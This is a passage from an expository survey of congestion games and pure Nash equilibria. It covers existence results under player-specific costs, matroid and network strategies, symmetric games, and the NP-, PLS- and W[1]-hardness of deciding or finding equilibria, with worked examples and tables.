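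The 2026 proof starts from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, which is to find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of a quadratic polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. At such a point, the derivative with respect to each variable is zero if the variable is strictly between 0 and 1, at least zero if the variable is 0, and at most zero if the variable is 1.

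Turning such a polynomial into the potential of a game requires removing the squares, because a player's expected cost depends linearly on her own probabilities. The obvious method, replacing each variable with two copies and each square with their product, can introduce false solutions. For example, the only solution of (z − ½)² is z = ½, but its replacement, (x − ½)(y − ½), has a solution at x = 0 and y = 1, where the copies disagree and neither value solves the original problem. In a game, this point would be a pure equilibrium that gives no information about the original polynomial.

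The new game always has a pure equilibrium, so the reduction must recover a solution of the original polynomial from pure equilibria as well as mixed ones. To do this, it adds control variables, each of which is the probability that some player chooses one of her two strategies. If any control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the corresponding copies have to agree, and their common value solves the original problem. If every control variable is 0 or 1, they describe a local optimum of a separate search over a fine grid of points, which can also be converted into a solution.

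This produces a game in which each player has two strategies and her payoff is the sum of her payoffs from two-player games with her neighbours. The construction then turns this game into a road network by adapting the grid of Ackermann and colleagues. Each player now has two rows, one for each strategy, and the routes of different players cross where their strategies affect each other's payoffs.

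The grid needs roads with fixed costs, but the theorem is about roads whose cost is proportional to the load. The proof approximates fixed costs by adding 16N³ extra players to each horizontal road, where N is the original number of players. These extra players can use only that road, so its load is always large and one more traveller barely changes the cost. The resulting network has on the order of N² roads and N⁵ players.

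## When an equilibrium can fail to exist, and where two strategies differ from three

Rosenthal's proof does not cover player-specific costs, and a game with such costs may have no pure equilibrium, even if all players add the same amount to the load. But large classes of these games still have one, and some of the existence proofs also give a fast way to find it.

### One player wants company, the other wants to be alone

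Suppose Ann and Bea each choose one of two identical rooms. Ann likes to be alone, so her cost is 1 in a room of her own and 2 in a shared one. Bea likes company, so her cost is 2 alone and 1 in a shared room. If they are in the same room, Ann lowers her cost by moving to the empty one. If they are in different rooms, Bea lowers hers by joining Ann. One of them can always gain by moving, so there is no pure equilibrium.

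This example, from Milchtaich and Zalkind's *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, is matching pennies with rooms in place of coins. It is a single-choice game with n = 2 and m = 2, the smallest nontrivial values.

The game differs from the common-cost model only in its player-specific costs, but its lack of an equilibrium also depends on Bea's cost falling as the load rises. When costs are common to all players, an equilibrium exists even if they fall with load. Player-specific costs also allow an equilibrium in every single-choice game where no cost falls as the load rises.

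### Adding players one at a time

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, proved that a single-choice game with equally weighted players always has a pure equilibrium, however many resources there are, if no player's cost for any resource falls as that resource's load rises. He also found games with unequal weights that have no pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich's motivation came partly from ecology. In a 1979 experiment, six sticklebacks feeding from the two ends of a tank spread out in proportion to the food supply, so that no fish could eat faster on average by changing ends. His theorem implies that a stable distribution exists for any number of fish and feeding places, even if the fish differ in their tastes or how much they fear predators, as long as all fish at the same place feed equally fast.

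The proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose n − 1 players are in equilibrium when another arrives and takes the resource that is best for her. That resource now has one extra user, and all other loads are unchanged. Players elsewhere have no new reason to move, because their resources are no more crowded and no other resource is less crowded. Only the players who share the newcomer's resource may want to leave. If one of them does, she moves to the resource that is now best for her, which becomes the only one with an extra user. Her arrival may in turn lead someone there to leave, and so on.

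No player moves twice in the chain of moves that follows an arrival. When a player moves, her new resource has one more user than before the arrival, and every other resource has the same number as before. For the rest of the chain, her resource never has more users than this and the others never have fewer, so her choice remains a best reply. The kth arrival therefore causes at most k moves, counting the arrival itself, and adding all n players takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 5,050 for 100 players.

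Here is a small case with three drivers and three roads. The entries are the costs with one, two and three users.

| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 5, 6 | 2, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Bea | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Cleo | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Ann arrives first and takes A at a cost of 1. Bea joins her at a cost of 2, which raises Ann's cost to 5, so Ann moves to B at a cost of 2. Cleo then joins Ann on B. This raises Ann's cost to 6, so she moves to C at a cost of 4. No player can now lower her cost by moving. The process takes five moves, counting arrivals, and the bound for three players is six.

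The same process never ends in the game with two rooms. Ann takes a room, Bea joins her, Ann leaves for the other room, and Bea follows. The argument that nobody moves twice fails here because Ann's departure makes the room worse for Bea, though it would make it better for a player who disliked crowds.

### Why the proof needs no potential

In a game with a potential, every sequence of improving moves ends. Milchtaich proves only that one carefully ordered sequence ends, which is enough for an equilibrium to exist. He also shows that some of these games have no potential.

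Take three roads again, and give each driver a favourite road that costs her 1 alone and 4 shared, a second choice that costs 2 alone and 3 shared, and a third road that always costs 100. Ann's favourite is C and her second choice is B. Bea's are A and C, and Cleo's are B and A. These costs satisfy the inequalities in Milchtaich's example, and the drivers can go round in a circle:

| Ann, Bea, Cleo | Next move | Mover's cost |
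|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | Ann to C | 2 → 1 |
| C, A, A | Bea to C | 4 → 3 |
| C, C, A | Cleo to B | 2 → 1 |
| C, C, B | Ann to B | 4 → 3 |
| B, C, B | Bea to A | 2 → 1 |
| B, A, B | Cleo to A | 4 → 3 |

The last of the six moves leads back to the first row. Every move is a best reply, so no function of the profile can fall with every best reply, because it would have to fall six times and end at its starting value. The game still has two pure equilibria, one in which all three drivers have their favourite roads and one in which all three have their second choices. The cycle depends on the order of moves. If Bea moves first from B, A, A, she goes to C and the drivers are in equilibrium.

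From any profile of any such game, some sequence of at most m·n(n + 1)/2 best replies leads to an equilibrium. Players who take turns at random will therefore reach one with probability one, but Ackermann (2009), in *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games*, conjectures from experiments that the expected number of moves can be exponential.

With only two resources, say roads A and B, the players' improving moves cannot form a cycle. Suppose they did, and consider a move from A that brings B to its highest load in the cycle. The driver who makes this move prefers B at its most crowded to A at its emptiest, so she never has a reason to return to A. But the cycle must bring her back to A, where she started, which is a contradiction. So every sequence of improving moves ends when there are two resources. With three, a sequence may never end, although an equilibrium exists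 in both cases.

Some kinds of cost rule out such circles for any number of resources. Martin Gairing, Burkhard Monien and Karsten Tiemann proved this for single-choice games in which each player's cost for a resource is its load times a player-specific constant. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that a potential also exists on parallel links if each player's cost combines a common cost function with a personal constant, for example by adding a fixed toll that differs between drivers.

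### Strategies with several resources

In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended Milchtaich's theorem to games in which each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, such as the spanning trees of a network. They proved this by giving each player one token for every resource she must choose and adding the tokens one at a time.

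A new token puts one extra user on one resource. If another user of that resource can now do better, the matroid condition guarantees that she has a best reply that swaps only this resource for another. There is then still only one resource with an extra user, and the chain continues as before. A token moves only to a resource that its owner would find cheaper even with the extra user there, so it cannot visit the same resource twice in one round. Reaching an equilibrium takes at most n²m·k² token moves, where k is the largest number of resources that any player must choose. For ten players building spanning trees in a network of ten fully linked nodes, the bound is 364,500 token moves, compared with 40,500 best replies when costs are common to all players.

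Takazawa shows that a pure Nash equilibrium still exists after a further change, in which each resource ranks the players and those with higher priority impose a larger, but finite, cost on those below them.

No condition wider than the matroid condition guarantees a pure equilibrium from the structure of the strategies alone. If a family of sets does not form the bases of a matroid, even after removing every set that contains another, Ackermann and colleagues can construct a two-player game from it with no pure equilibrium. Both players' strategies have the structure of that family, and all costs are positive and never fall as load increases. In the construction, each player effectively chooses between one resource and two others.

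Ackermann places this choice on a triangle of roads. Ann and Bea both live at S, Ann works at T, and Bea works at U. Each can drive straight to work or go through the other's workplace. Their costs with one and two users are:

| | Road ST | Road SU | Road TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20, 21 | 12, 15 | 4, 10 |
| Bea | 1, 21 | 5, 15 | 3, 10 |

In each of the four profiles, one of them would gain by switching:

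| Ann | Bea | Their costs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 20, 5 | Ann takes the detour, for 15 + 4 = 19 |
| Detour | Direct | 19, 15 | Bea takes the detour, for 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Detour | Detour | 22, 11 | Ann goes direct, for 21 |
| Direct | Detour | 21, 24 | Bea goes direct, for 5 |

Two players, two strategies each and three resources are therefore enough for an equilibrium to be missing, even though nobody likes a crowd.

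The construction lets us choose which resources the two players share. When that choice is restricted, equilibria can exist without the matroid condition. Milchtaich (2006), in *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games*, studied networks in which all players have the same origin and destination and may use every road. The Wheatstone network is one such network that always has a pure equilibrium. It has a road from the origin to each of two junctions, u and v, a road from each junction to the destination, and a one-way road from u to v.

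The routes in this network do not form a matroid, but the game is equivalent to one on three parallel links. Every player must leave the origin by one of two roads, so the load on one is n minus the load on the other. We can therefore drop one road and adjust the cost of the other so that each player's gain from any switch stays the same. The same step works for the two roads into the destination, and Milchtaich's 1996 theorem applies to the parallel links that remain.

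Adding one direct road from the origin to the destination removes the guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Another of his examples has two roads from the origin to a town, two from the town to the destination, and two bypasses. With suitable costs, each of the three players has only two routes worth considering, one bypass and one route through the town. Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 3, player 2 the opposite of player 1, and player 3 the opposite of player 2. Since three is odd, they cannot all succeed, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

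If some roads are closed to some players, a pure equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) states that, with such restrictions, every finite game is equivalent to a network congestion game with player-specific costs. This includes games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

### Identical players with two or three strategies

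So far the players have had different costs. The symmetric games here are anonymous games in which all players have the same strategies and the same payoff function. The payoff from a strategy may depend on the loads of all the strategies, whereas the cost of a road depends only on its own load.

*Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) proved that every symmetric game with two strategies has a pure equilibrium. *Computing Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Compact Symmetric Games* (Ryan, Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) gives the following short proof.

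Suppose the two strategies are Left and Right, and everyone starts on Right. As long as some player on Right would gain by switching to Left, one such player switches. This must stop, because each switch leaves fewer players on Right, and when it does, no player on Right would gain by switching. If anyone is on Left, the last player to switch gained by moving, so she would lose by going back. The others on Left are in the same position, so they would lose too. The profile is therefore a pure equilibrium.

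The payoffs may rise and fall with the load in any way. Ryan and colleagues also point out that Rosenthal's theorem gives the same result. If x players use Left, then n − x use Right, so the load on one strategy determines the load on the other. Each strategy's payoff therefore depends only on its own load, so the game is a single-choice game with common costs. The theorem does not apply to the game of Ann, Bea and the two rooms, because its players have different preferences.

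Three strategies are enough for a symmetric game to have no pure equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows. After a tie, either player could have won by switching, and otherwise the loser could have, so none of the nine strategy profiles is a pure equilibrium.

The proof for two strategies fails for rock-paper-scissors because the players can return to an earlier load vector without reversing a step. With only Left and Right, the possible load vectors lie in a line, so returning to an earlier one requires reversing a step. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first player has rock and the second has paper. The first switches to scissors, the second to rock, and the first to paper. Each move turns a loss into a win, yet the load vector is again one rock and one paper. The argument from Rosenthal's theorem also fails, because a lone rock player wins or loses depending on the other player's choice,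 even though the load on rock is 1 either way.

### Mixing players who avoid crowds with players who seek them

The game with two rooms is the smallest member of a family for which Milchtaich and Zalkind settled existence completely. There are m identical rooms and n players, and at least one player is of each type. Averse players want as few others in their room as possible, and seekers want as many as possible. The exact costs don't matter, because the rooms are identical and a player only needs to know whether a move would leave her with more company or less. If s is the number of seekers, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when

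(n − 1)/m is less than s − 1, or (n − 1)/m is a whole number.

To see why, consider where the seekers can be in an equilibrium. A seeker stays put only if her room has at least one more occupant than every other room. Only one room can satisfy this, so all the seekers are in it. An averse player stays put only if no other room has at least two fewer occupants than hers. This leaves two possibilities:

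- An averse player shares the seekers' room. Every other room must then have exactly one occupant fewer. If that number is k, there are mk + 1 players in all, so (n − 1)/m = k is a whole number.
- The seekers have their room to themselves. Each of the other m − 1 rooms can then hold at most s − 1 averse players, so there are at most s + (m − 1)(s − 1) players in all. This is the same as saying that (n − 1)/m is at most s − 1.

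Conversely, players who arrange themselves in either of these ways, with the averse players spread as evenly as possible, are in equilibrium.

With three rooms and two seekers, s − 1 is 1, and the answer changes as averse players join:

| Averse players | n | (n − 1)/3 | Pure equilibrium? | Occupants of the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | Yes | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 2, 1, 1 |
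| 3 | 5 | 4/3 | No | |
| 4 | 6 | 5/3 | No | |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | Yes | 3, 2, 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 7/3 | No | |

In the row with five averse players, there is an equilibrium in which the two seekers share the first room with one averse player and the other four are in pairs. Anyone who left the first room would be the third occupant of another room, and so no better off. An averse player who left a pair would be worse off, in a room of three or four.

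No such arrangement exists with three averse players. If the seekers have a room to themselves, the other two rooms can hold only one averse player each, which leaves the third player without a room. If she joins the seekers, she shares with two people and would rather move to another room, where she would share with only one.

When (n − 1)/m is a whole number, every sequence of best replies ends in an equilibrium. In the other games that have an equilibrium, best replies can cycle, but some sequence always leads to one. These equilibria are stable only against moves by single players. If there are at least two seekers, they would all gain by moving together to a room with a larger number of averse players.

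### Which departures create a decision problem

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be easy even when one is not guaranteed. For example, checking Milchtaich and Zalkind's condition takes one division. By contrast, Ackermann shows that the problem is NP-complete for road networks with player-specific costs, even with two players. Ryan and colleagues prove that it is also NP-complete for symmetric games with three or more strategies if the number of players is written in binary and logical circuits compute the payoffs.

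With equal weights, the cases are:

| Costs or payoffs | Strategies | Can a pure equilibrium be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Common costs, rising or falling | Any sets of resources | No |
| Player-specific costs that never fall | Single resources | No |
| Player-specific costs that never fall | Bases of matroids | No |
| Player-specific costs that never fall | Paths and other sets | Yes, even with two players and three resources |
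| Player-specific costs that may fall | Single resources | Yes, even with two players and two resources |
| Same payoff function for all players | Two | No |
| Same payoff function for all players | Three or more | Yes, even with two players |

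## What makes deciding existence NP-complete

Deciding existence becomes hard when a game contains a smaller game with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, that the players can avoid only by solving a hard problem. Most hardness proofs build such a game from an NP-complete problem, using the players' strategies to encode a candidate solution. If the candidate fails, two players end up in the smaller game, where one of them can always gain by switching strategies. The whole game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the original problem has a solution.

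The difficulty can come from the many routes through a large network, from a number of strategies that grows with the number of players, or from payoffs that depend on which players choose which strategies. Players have equal weight in all these cases, but Juliane Dunkel and Andreas Schulz proved that the problem is also NP-complete when players have different weights.

### Two players in a large network

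With two players, deciding existence is easy if their strategies are listed, but a road network can have too many paths to list. Ackermann and Skopalik prove that deciding existence in two-player network games is NP-complete if costs are player-specific, even when costs never fall as the load rises.

Their proof for one-way roads starts from the disjoint paths problem, which is to decide whether one traveller can get from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ without sharing a road. Steven Fortune, John Hopcroft and James Wyllie showed in 1980 that this problem is NP-complete.

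The reduction replaces each road of the network with a gadget, a small network of seven roads. Player 1 travels from s₁ to t₁ and player 2 from s₂ to t₂. Everyone who uses a gadget must take its entry road. After that, player 1 can take roads 1, 5 and 4, or road 6 alone. Player 2 can take roads 1 and 2, or roads 3 and 4. Their costs with one and two users are as follows, where M is a number larger than the total of all the other costs:

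| Road | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0, M | 0, M |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 20 |
| 2 | M, M | 1, 1 |
| 3 | M, M | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 20 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | M, M |
| 6 | 5, 5 | M, M |

The players can meet on road 1, which hurts only player 2, or on road 4, which hurts only player 1. A player who has the gadget to herself takes her cheapest route, at a cost of 3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. If both enter, each pays M on the entry road, and one of them can always lower the rest of her cost:

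| Player 1 | Player 2 | Costs in addition to M | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 21 | Player 2 to roads 3 and 4, for 10 |
| 1, 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 22, 10 | Player 1 to road 6, for 5 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 5, 10 | Player 2 to roads 1 and 2, for 2 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 5, 2 | Player 1 to roads 1, 5 and 4, for 3 |

Suppose the original network has two disjoint paths. Let each player follow one of them and take her lowest-cost route through every gadget. A player may still switch to a shorter path, but not to one that shares a gadget with the other player, because the entry road would add M to her cost. Every switch therefore keeps the paths disjoint and leaves the other player's cost unchanged. It also shortens the mover's path by at least one gadget, so the switching soon stops at an equilibrium.

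Now suppose the game has a pure equilibrium. If the players shared a gadget, one of them could gain by changing her route inside it and keeping the rest of her path, as the table shows. So they share no gadget, and their paths correspond to disjoint paths in the original network.

This reduction does not work for two-way roads. For those, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour found a polynomial-time algorithm for disjoint paths with any fixed number of travellers. Ackermann and Skopalik therefore start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each of the three items in a clause is called a literal.

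In this version, one player sets the variables and the other checks the clauses. For each variable, the first player takes one of two branches. One branch has a road for every clause containing the variable, and the other has a road for every clause containing its negation. The second player passes through the clauses one by one, and at each she must take the road for one of its three literals. The first player's branches are made of these same roads, and a road costs her M if the first player is also on it. A literal therefore counts as true when the first player has left its roads free.

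If some assignment makes every clause true, the first player can leave a free road in each clause. The second player then reaches her destination at no cost, and neither player can do better. If no assignment does, the first player always blocks some clause completely. The second player avoids the cost M by taking a shortcut from that clause to a triangle of roads, which the first player must also cross. The costs there are the same as in Ann and Bea's drive to work in the previous section, so one of the two players always wants to change her route.

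### Roads with limited room

A game can also lack a pure equilibrium when all players have the same cost functions, if resources have limited capacity. In *Congestion Games with Capacitated Resources*, Gourvès, Monnot and colleagues give each resource a capacity and a priority order of the players. When too many players choose a resource, those with the highest priority use it and the others have an infinite cost. Rosenthal's argument fails because two players who choose the same resource may have different costs.

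Suppose Ann has priority over Bea on every resource, and each of them chooses either resource x or the pair y and z. Resources x and z each have room for one player, and x costs 2 while z is free. Resource y has room for both players, and costs 3 if one uses it but nothing if both do.

| Ann | Bea | Their costs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 2, infinite | Bea to y and z, for 3 |
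| x | y and z | 2, 3 | Ann to y and z, for 0 |
| y and z | y and z | 0, infinite | Bea to x, for 2 |
| y and z | x | 3, 2 | Ann to x, for 2 |

Ann always gains by following Bea, who then has to leave, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Such an example needs at least three resources, because Gourvès and colleagues prove that every such game with two resources has a pure equilibrium. Single-choice games with capacities also always have one, and players who keep making improving moves reach it within O(n⁴m) moves.

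In general, deciding existence is NP-complete even for two players with the same origin and destination. The proof starts from Partition, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers add up to 2B. The network contains a chain with one step for each number, where a player chooses between a road that costs that number and a free road. Either road costs B + 2 if both players use it. The road into the chain is free if both players use it but costs B + 2 if only one does. If both players take the chain and never share a road within it, one of them takes the costly road at each step, so their costs add up to 2B.

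Two bypasses lead around the chain, and each has room for one player. The first has cost B. The second has cost B − 1, plus the cost of a last stretch, which is 2 for one user and 0 for two. If the numbers can be split into two groups that each sum to B, both players can use the chain at a cost of exactly B each, and neither bypass has a lower cost. For example, if the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, one player's cost is 1 + 4 and the other's is 2 + 3.

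The numbers 1, 3, 3 and 3 also add up to 10, but the most even split is 4 and 6. The player whose cost is 6 leaves for the first bypass, which costs 5. The other player is now alone on the chain, where the entry road by itself costs 7, so she leaves too. On the two bypasses they face the same choices as Ann and Bea in the table, and there is no equilibrium.

### As many strategies as players

In these networks, two players have exponentially many routes. A game can also be hard when each player has a short list of strategies and cannot even tell the other players apart. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, study anonymous games in which all players have the same strategies. They distinguish four classes:

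| Class | A player's payoff depends on | Same payoff function for all? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Her strategy and the numbers of others on each | Not necessarily | Single-choice games with player-specific costs |
| Symmetric | Her strategy and the numbers of others on each | Yes | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Self-anonymous | The load vector alone | Not necessarily | Matching pennies |
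| Self-symmetric | The load vector alone | Yes | A team that shares one payoff |

Matching pennies is self-anonymous because the first player wins if the number of heads is 0 or 2, and the second wins if it is 1.

If the number of strategies is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms exist for all four classes. If it grows in proportion to the number of players, deciding existence is NP-complete for anonymous, symmetric and self-anonymous games. Self-symmetric games always have a pure equilibrium, because any profile that maximizes the players' shared payoff is one, but finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when the number of strategies grows this way. In the hard cases a logical circuit computes the payoffs, because a table listing them for every division of players among strategies would be too long. Fifty players can divide among three strategies in 1,326 ways, but among 50 strategies in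 about 5 × 10^28 ways.

The proofs use this large number of load vectors to encode circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. In the construction for self-anonymous games, every player has a "true" and a "false" strategy for each input, plus a single "pass" strategy. A profile represents a setting of the inputs if exactly one player chooses a value for each input and all the remaining players pass.

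Suppose the circuit computes "x and not y", and Ann, Bea and Cleo each have the five strategies "x true", "x false", "y true", "y false" and "pass". If one of them chooses "x true", another "y false" and the third passes, all three get a payoff of 1. In any other profile, Cleo still gets 1, but Ann gets 1 only if an even number of players pass, and Bea only if an odd number do. Whichever of Ann and Bea gets 0 can get 1 by switching between passing and not passing, since this changes the number of players who pass by one. The only equilibria are therefore the profiles that satisfy the circuit. There are six, because any player can take any of the three roles.

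This does not work for symmetric games, where the rules cannot single out Ann and Bea. Suppose there are as many players as inputs, at least two, and that nobody can pass. If the profile spells out a satisfying setting, everyone gets 2. Otherwise the payoffs are:

- A player who chooses "true" for some input gets 2 if somebody else chooses "false" for the same input, and 0 if nobody does.
- A player who chooses "false" gets 1 if nobody chooses "true" for the same input, and 0 if somebody does.

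No profile of this second kind is an equilibrium. If everyone has chosen "false", any player can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by choosing "true" for an input where another player has chosen "false". If someone has chosen "true", then she or a player who shares her input has a payoff of 0. The player with 0 can get a payoff of 1 by choosing "false" for an input that none of the others uses. Such an input exists because there is one more input than there are other players.

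For self-symmetric games, Brandt and colleagues start from a circuit whose output is a number. Finding a setting of the inputs at which no single change increases this number is PLS-complete. When the players' choices encode a setting, they all receive the output plus a bonus. Otherwise they receive less, depending on how far their choices are from encoding one. A player who switches between "true" and "false" changes one input, so the equilibria are exactly the settings that no single change improves. The proof needs exponentially many different payoffs. With only polynomially many, repeated improvement finds an equilibrium quickly, because every move raises the common payoff.

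Brandt and colleagues left open the case of exponentially many players with a constant number of strategies. The NP-completeness result of Ryan and colleagues, described in the previous section, covers this case for symmetric games with three or more strategies.

### Two strategies and many different neighbours

With two strategies, an anonymous game with n players has only n + 1 load vectors. The problem can still be NP-complete with two strategies if payoffs depend on which players choose each one. The standard model is a graphical game, in which each player's payoff depends on her own strategy and on those of a few other players, her neighbours. One player may be another's neighbour without the reverse being true.

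A pair of players who play matching pennies only under some condition gives a short reduction from 3-SAT to these games. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, use such pairs in a related proof. The reduction needs three kinds of player, each with two strategies:

- For each variable, one player chooses true or false. Her payoff is the same whatever happens.
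- For each clause, a checker chooses yes or no. She does best by choosing yes if the players for her three variables make the clause true, and no if they do not.
- For each clause, two more players choose heads or tails. If the checker has chosen no, they play matching pennies. If she has chosen yes, their payoffs are constant.

If an assignment makes every clause true, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the variable players choose that assignment and the checkers choose yes, because nobody can gain by switching. Conversely, in any pure equilibrium all the checkers choose yes, since otherwise two players would be playing matching pennies. Each checker chooses yes only if her clause is true, so the variable players' choices form a satisfying assignment.

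The game is not much larger than the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a game with 1,300 players. Each of the 400 checkers needs a payoff table with 2^4 = 16 entries, each of the 800 matching-pennies players needs one with 2^3 = 8, and each of the 100 variable players needs one with two. The tables have 13,000 entries in total, although the game has 2^1300 profiles.

The earlier proof by Gottlob and colleagues gives every player a third strategy, "undecided", besides true and false, instead of adding extra pairs of players. The player for a false clause prefers "undecided", and when she chooses it, the players for the clause's variables prefer it too. Once they switch, she does better with "false", and after she changes, they prefer to go back to true or false.

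*Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries* (Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, 2010) shows that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure Nash equilibrium remains NP-complete even when every player has two strategies, two neighbours and the same payoff function. If each player has only one neighbour, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

In the construction, every player chooses 0 or 1. A player's payoff is 1 if she chooses 0 when both her neighbours choose 1, or if she chooses 1 when at least one neighbour chooses 0. Otherwise it is 0. In equilibrium she therefore acts as a NAND gate, and any logical circuit can be built from NAND gates. To represent a free input, the construction uses three players who are all neighbours of one another. They are in equilibrium exactly when two of them choose 1 and the third chooses 0, so any one of them can choose either 0 or 1.

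The construction must also rule out equilibria in which the circuit's output is false. It includes a player X whose choice is always the opposite of the output, and five more players with these neighbours:

| Player | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| A | B and E |
| B | X and C |
| C | X and A |
| D | X and A |
| E | X and D |

If X chooses 1, C and D must do the opposite of A. B and E must do the opposite of C and D, so they make the same choice as A. But A must do the opposite of B and E, so the five players have no pure equilibrium. If X chooses 0, the five players are in equilibrium when A chooses 0 and the others choose 1. The whole game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit's output true.

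### Networks that are nearly trees

Two strategies are enough for hardness, so limiting p does not make graphical games easy. A simple pattern of connections between neighbours can help. Treewidth is a common measure of this, and it is low when a network resembles a tree. A network has treewidth at most w if one can cover it with overlapping groups of at most w + 1 players and join the groups into a tree. Every pair of neighbours must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given player must be connected in the tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a network in which all n players are neighbours has treewidth n − 1. Pathwidth is defined the same way, except that the groups form a line.

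Gottlob and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for games of bounded treewidth whose payoffs are listed in tables. This result depends on the tables, because deciding existence is NP-complete even on trees if short programs compute the payoffs. Suppose Ann is a neighbour of Bea and of many players who each set one variable of a formula. If their choices make the formula false, Ann wants to match Bea, and if they make it true, she does not care. Bea always wants to differ from Ann. The network is a star with Ann at the centre, and the game has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A short program can compute Ann's payoffs, but a table of them would be exponentially long.

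Now let each player have at most p strategies and at most Δ neighbours who affect her payoff. The obvious algorithm goes through the groups one by one and records which combinations of strategies are still possible. Whether a player's strategy is a best reply depends on what all her neighbours do, so the algorithm keeps track of everyone in the group and all their neighbours. Its running time is therefore about p^((Δ+1)w) times a fixed power of the size of the game.

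In July 2026, Lampis and Lu showed that one can store less. When the groups form a line, some of a player's neighbours have already appeared by the time the algorithm reaches a given group, and the rest are still to come. It is enough to keep track of whichever set is smaller, which is at most half of them, except at the moment when the larger part changes. In a tree, three branches may meet at one group, and the same idea saves only about a third. For Δ = 3 and a width of 5, the main factor in the running time is:

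| Algorithm | Exponent of p | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious method, treewidth | (Δ + 1) · w = 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |
| Lampis and Lu, treewidth | ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋ · w = 15 | 32,768 | about 14.3 million |
| Lampis and Lu, pathwidth | ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋ · w = 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For odd Δ, a base smaller than p with the same pathwidth exponent would also give an algorithm faster than any now known for satisfiability on formulas of small pathwidth. Lampis and Lu leave open whether the treewidth exponent can be improved.

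Lampis and Lu also correct a mistake in a 2015 algorithm by Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen, in which the exponent of p depended on the treewidth but not on Δ. They give a game with four players on which it fails. Ann and Dan have constant payoffs. If they choose the same strategy, Bea wants to match Cleo and Cleo wants to differ from Bea. If they choose different strategies, Bea wants to differ and Cleo wants to match. Bea and Cleo are therefore always playing matching pennies, so there is no equilibrium. The algorithm wrongly reports one because it discards Ann's strategy before it processes Dan's, and so cannot check whether the two are the same.

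A repair is unlikely to work, because the problem is W[1]-hard for treewidth even when p = 2. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether, in a network whose nodes are divided into k groups, one can choose a node from each group so that all the chosen nodes are linked to each other. If each group has 1,000 nodes, ten players with two strategies each can encode the choice from one group in binary. For every pair of groups, a checker tests whether the two chosen nodes are linked, and two more players play matching pennies if the nodes are not linked.

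For five groups, this gives 50 players who choose nodes and 30 players who check pairs. Every connection involves at least one of the 30 checkers, so the treewidth is at most 30, however many nodes each group has. An FPT algorithm for treewidth would therefore give an FPT algorithm for the original problem with parameter k. Δ does grow with the size of the groups, but only logarithmically. For example, each checker has 22 neighbours when the groups have 1,000 nodes. Even this slow growth is enough to allow a running time in which the size of the groups is raised to a power that depends on k, as in an XP algorithm.

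### When one profile is already hard to check

All the problems so far are in NP, because an algorithm can check a proposed equilibrium in polynomial time. In road networks, the algorithm finds each player's best reply by computing a shortest path, which works because the cost of each road depends only on its own load.

Resource graph games drop this condition. A strategy is still a set of resources, but the cost of a resource may also depend on the loads of other resources. For instance, traffic on one road can slow down drivers on a road that crosses it. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (Harks, Klimm and Matuschke, 2021) proves that checking whether a given profile is a pure equilibrium is coNP-complete in these games, even with a single player.

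In their proof, one driver can either take a direct road at a cost of 1 or cross a network in which certain pairs of roads are forbidden. A road in a forbidden pair costs her 1 if she also uses the other road in that pair. Otherwise, roads in the network are free. The direct road is an equilibrium exactly when every path through the network contains a forbidden pair, since a path without one would be free. Deciding whether a free path exists is NP-complete, so there is unlikely to be a short proof that none exists.

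An earlier version of the paper, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (2020), contains a similar argument without a network. The player chooses one literal from each clause of a 3-SAT formula and incurs a cost whenever two of her choices contradict each other, such as "x" and "not x". She has a zero-cost strategy exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

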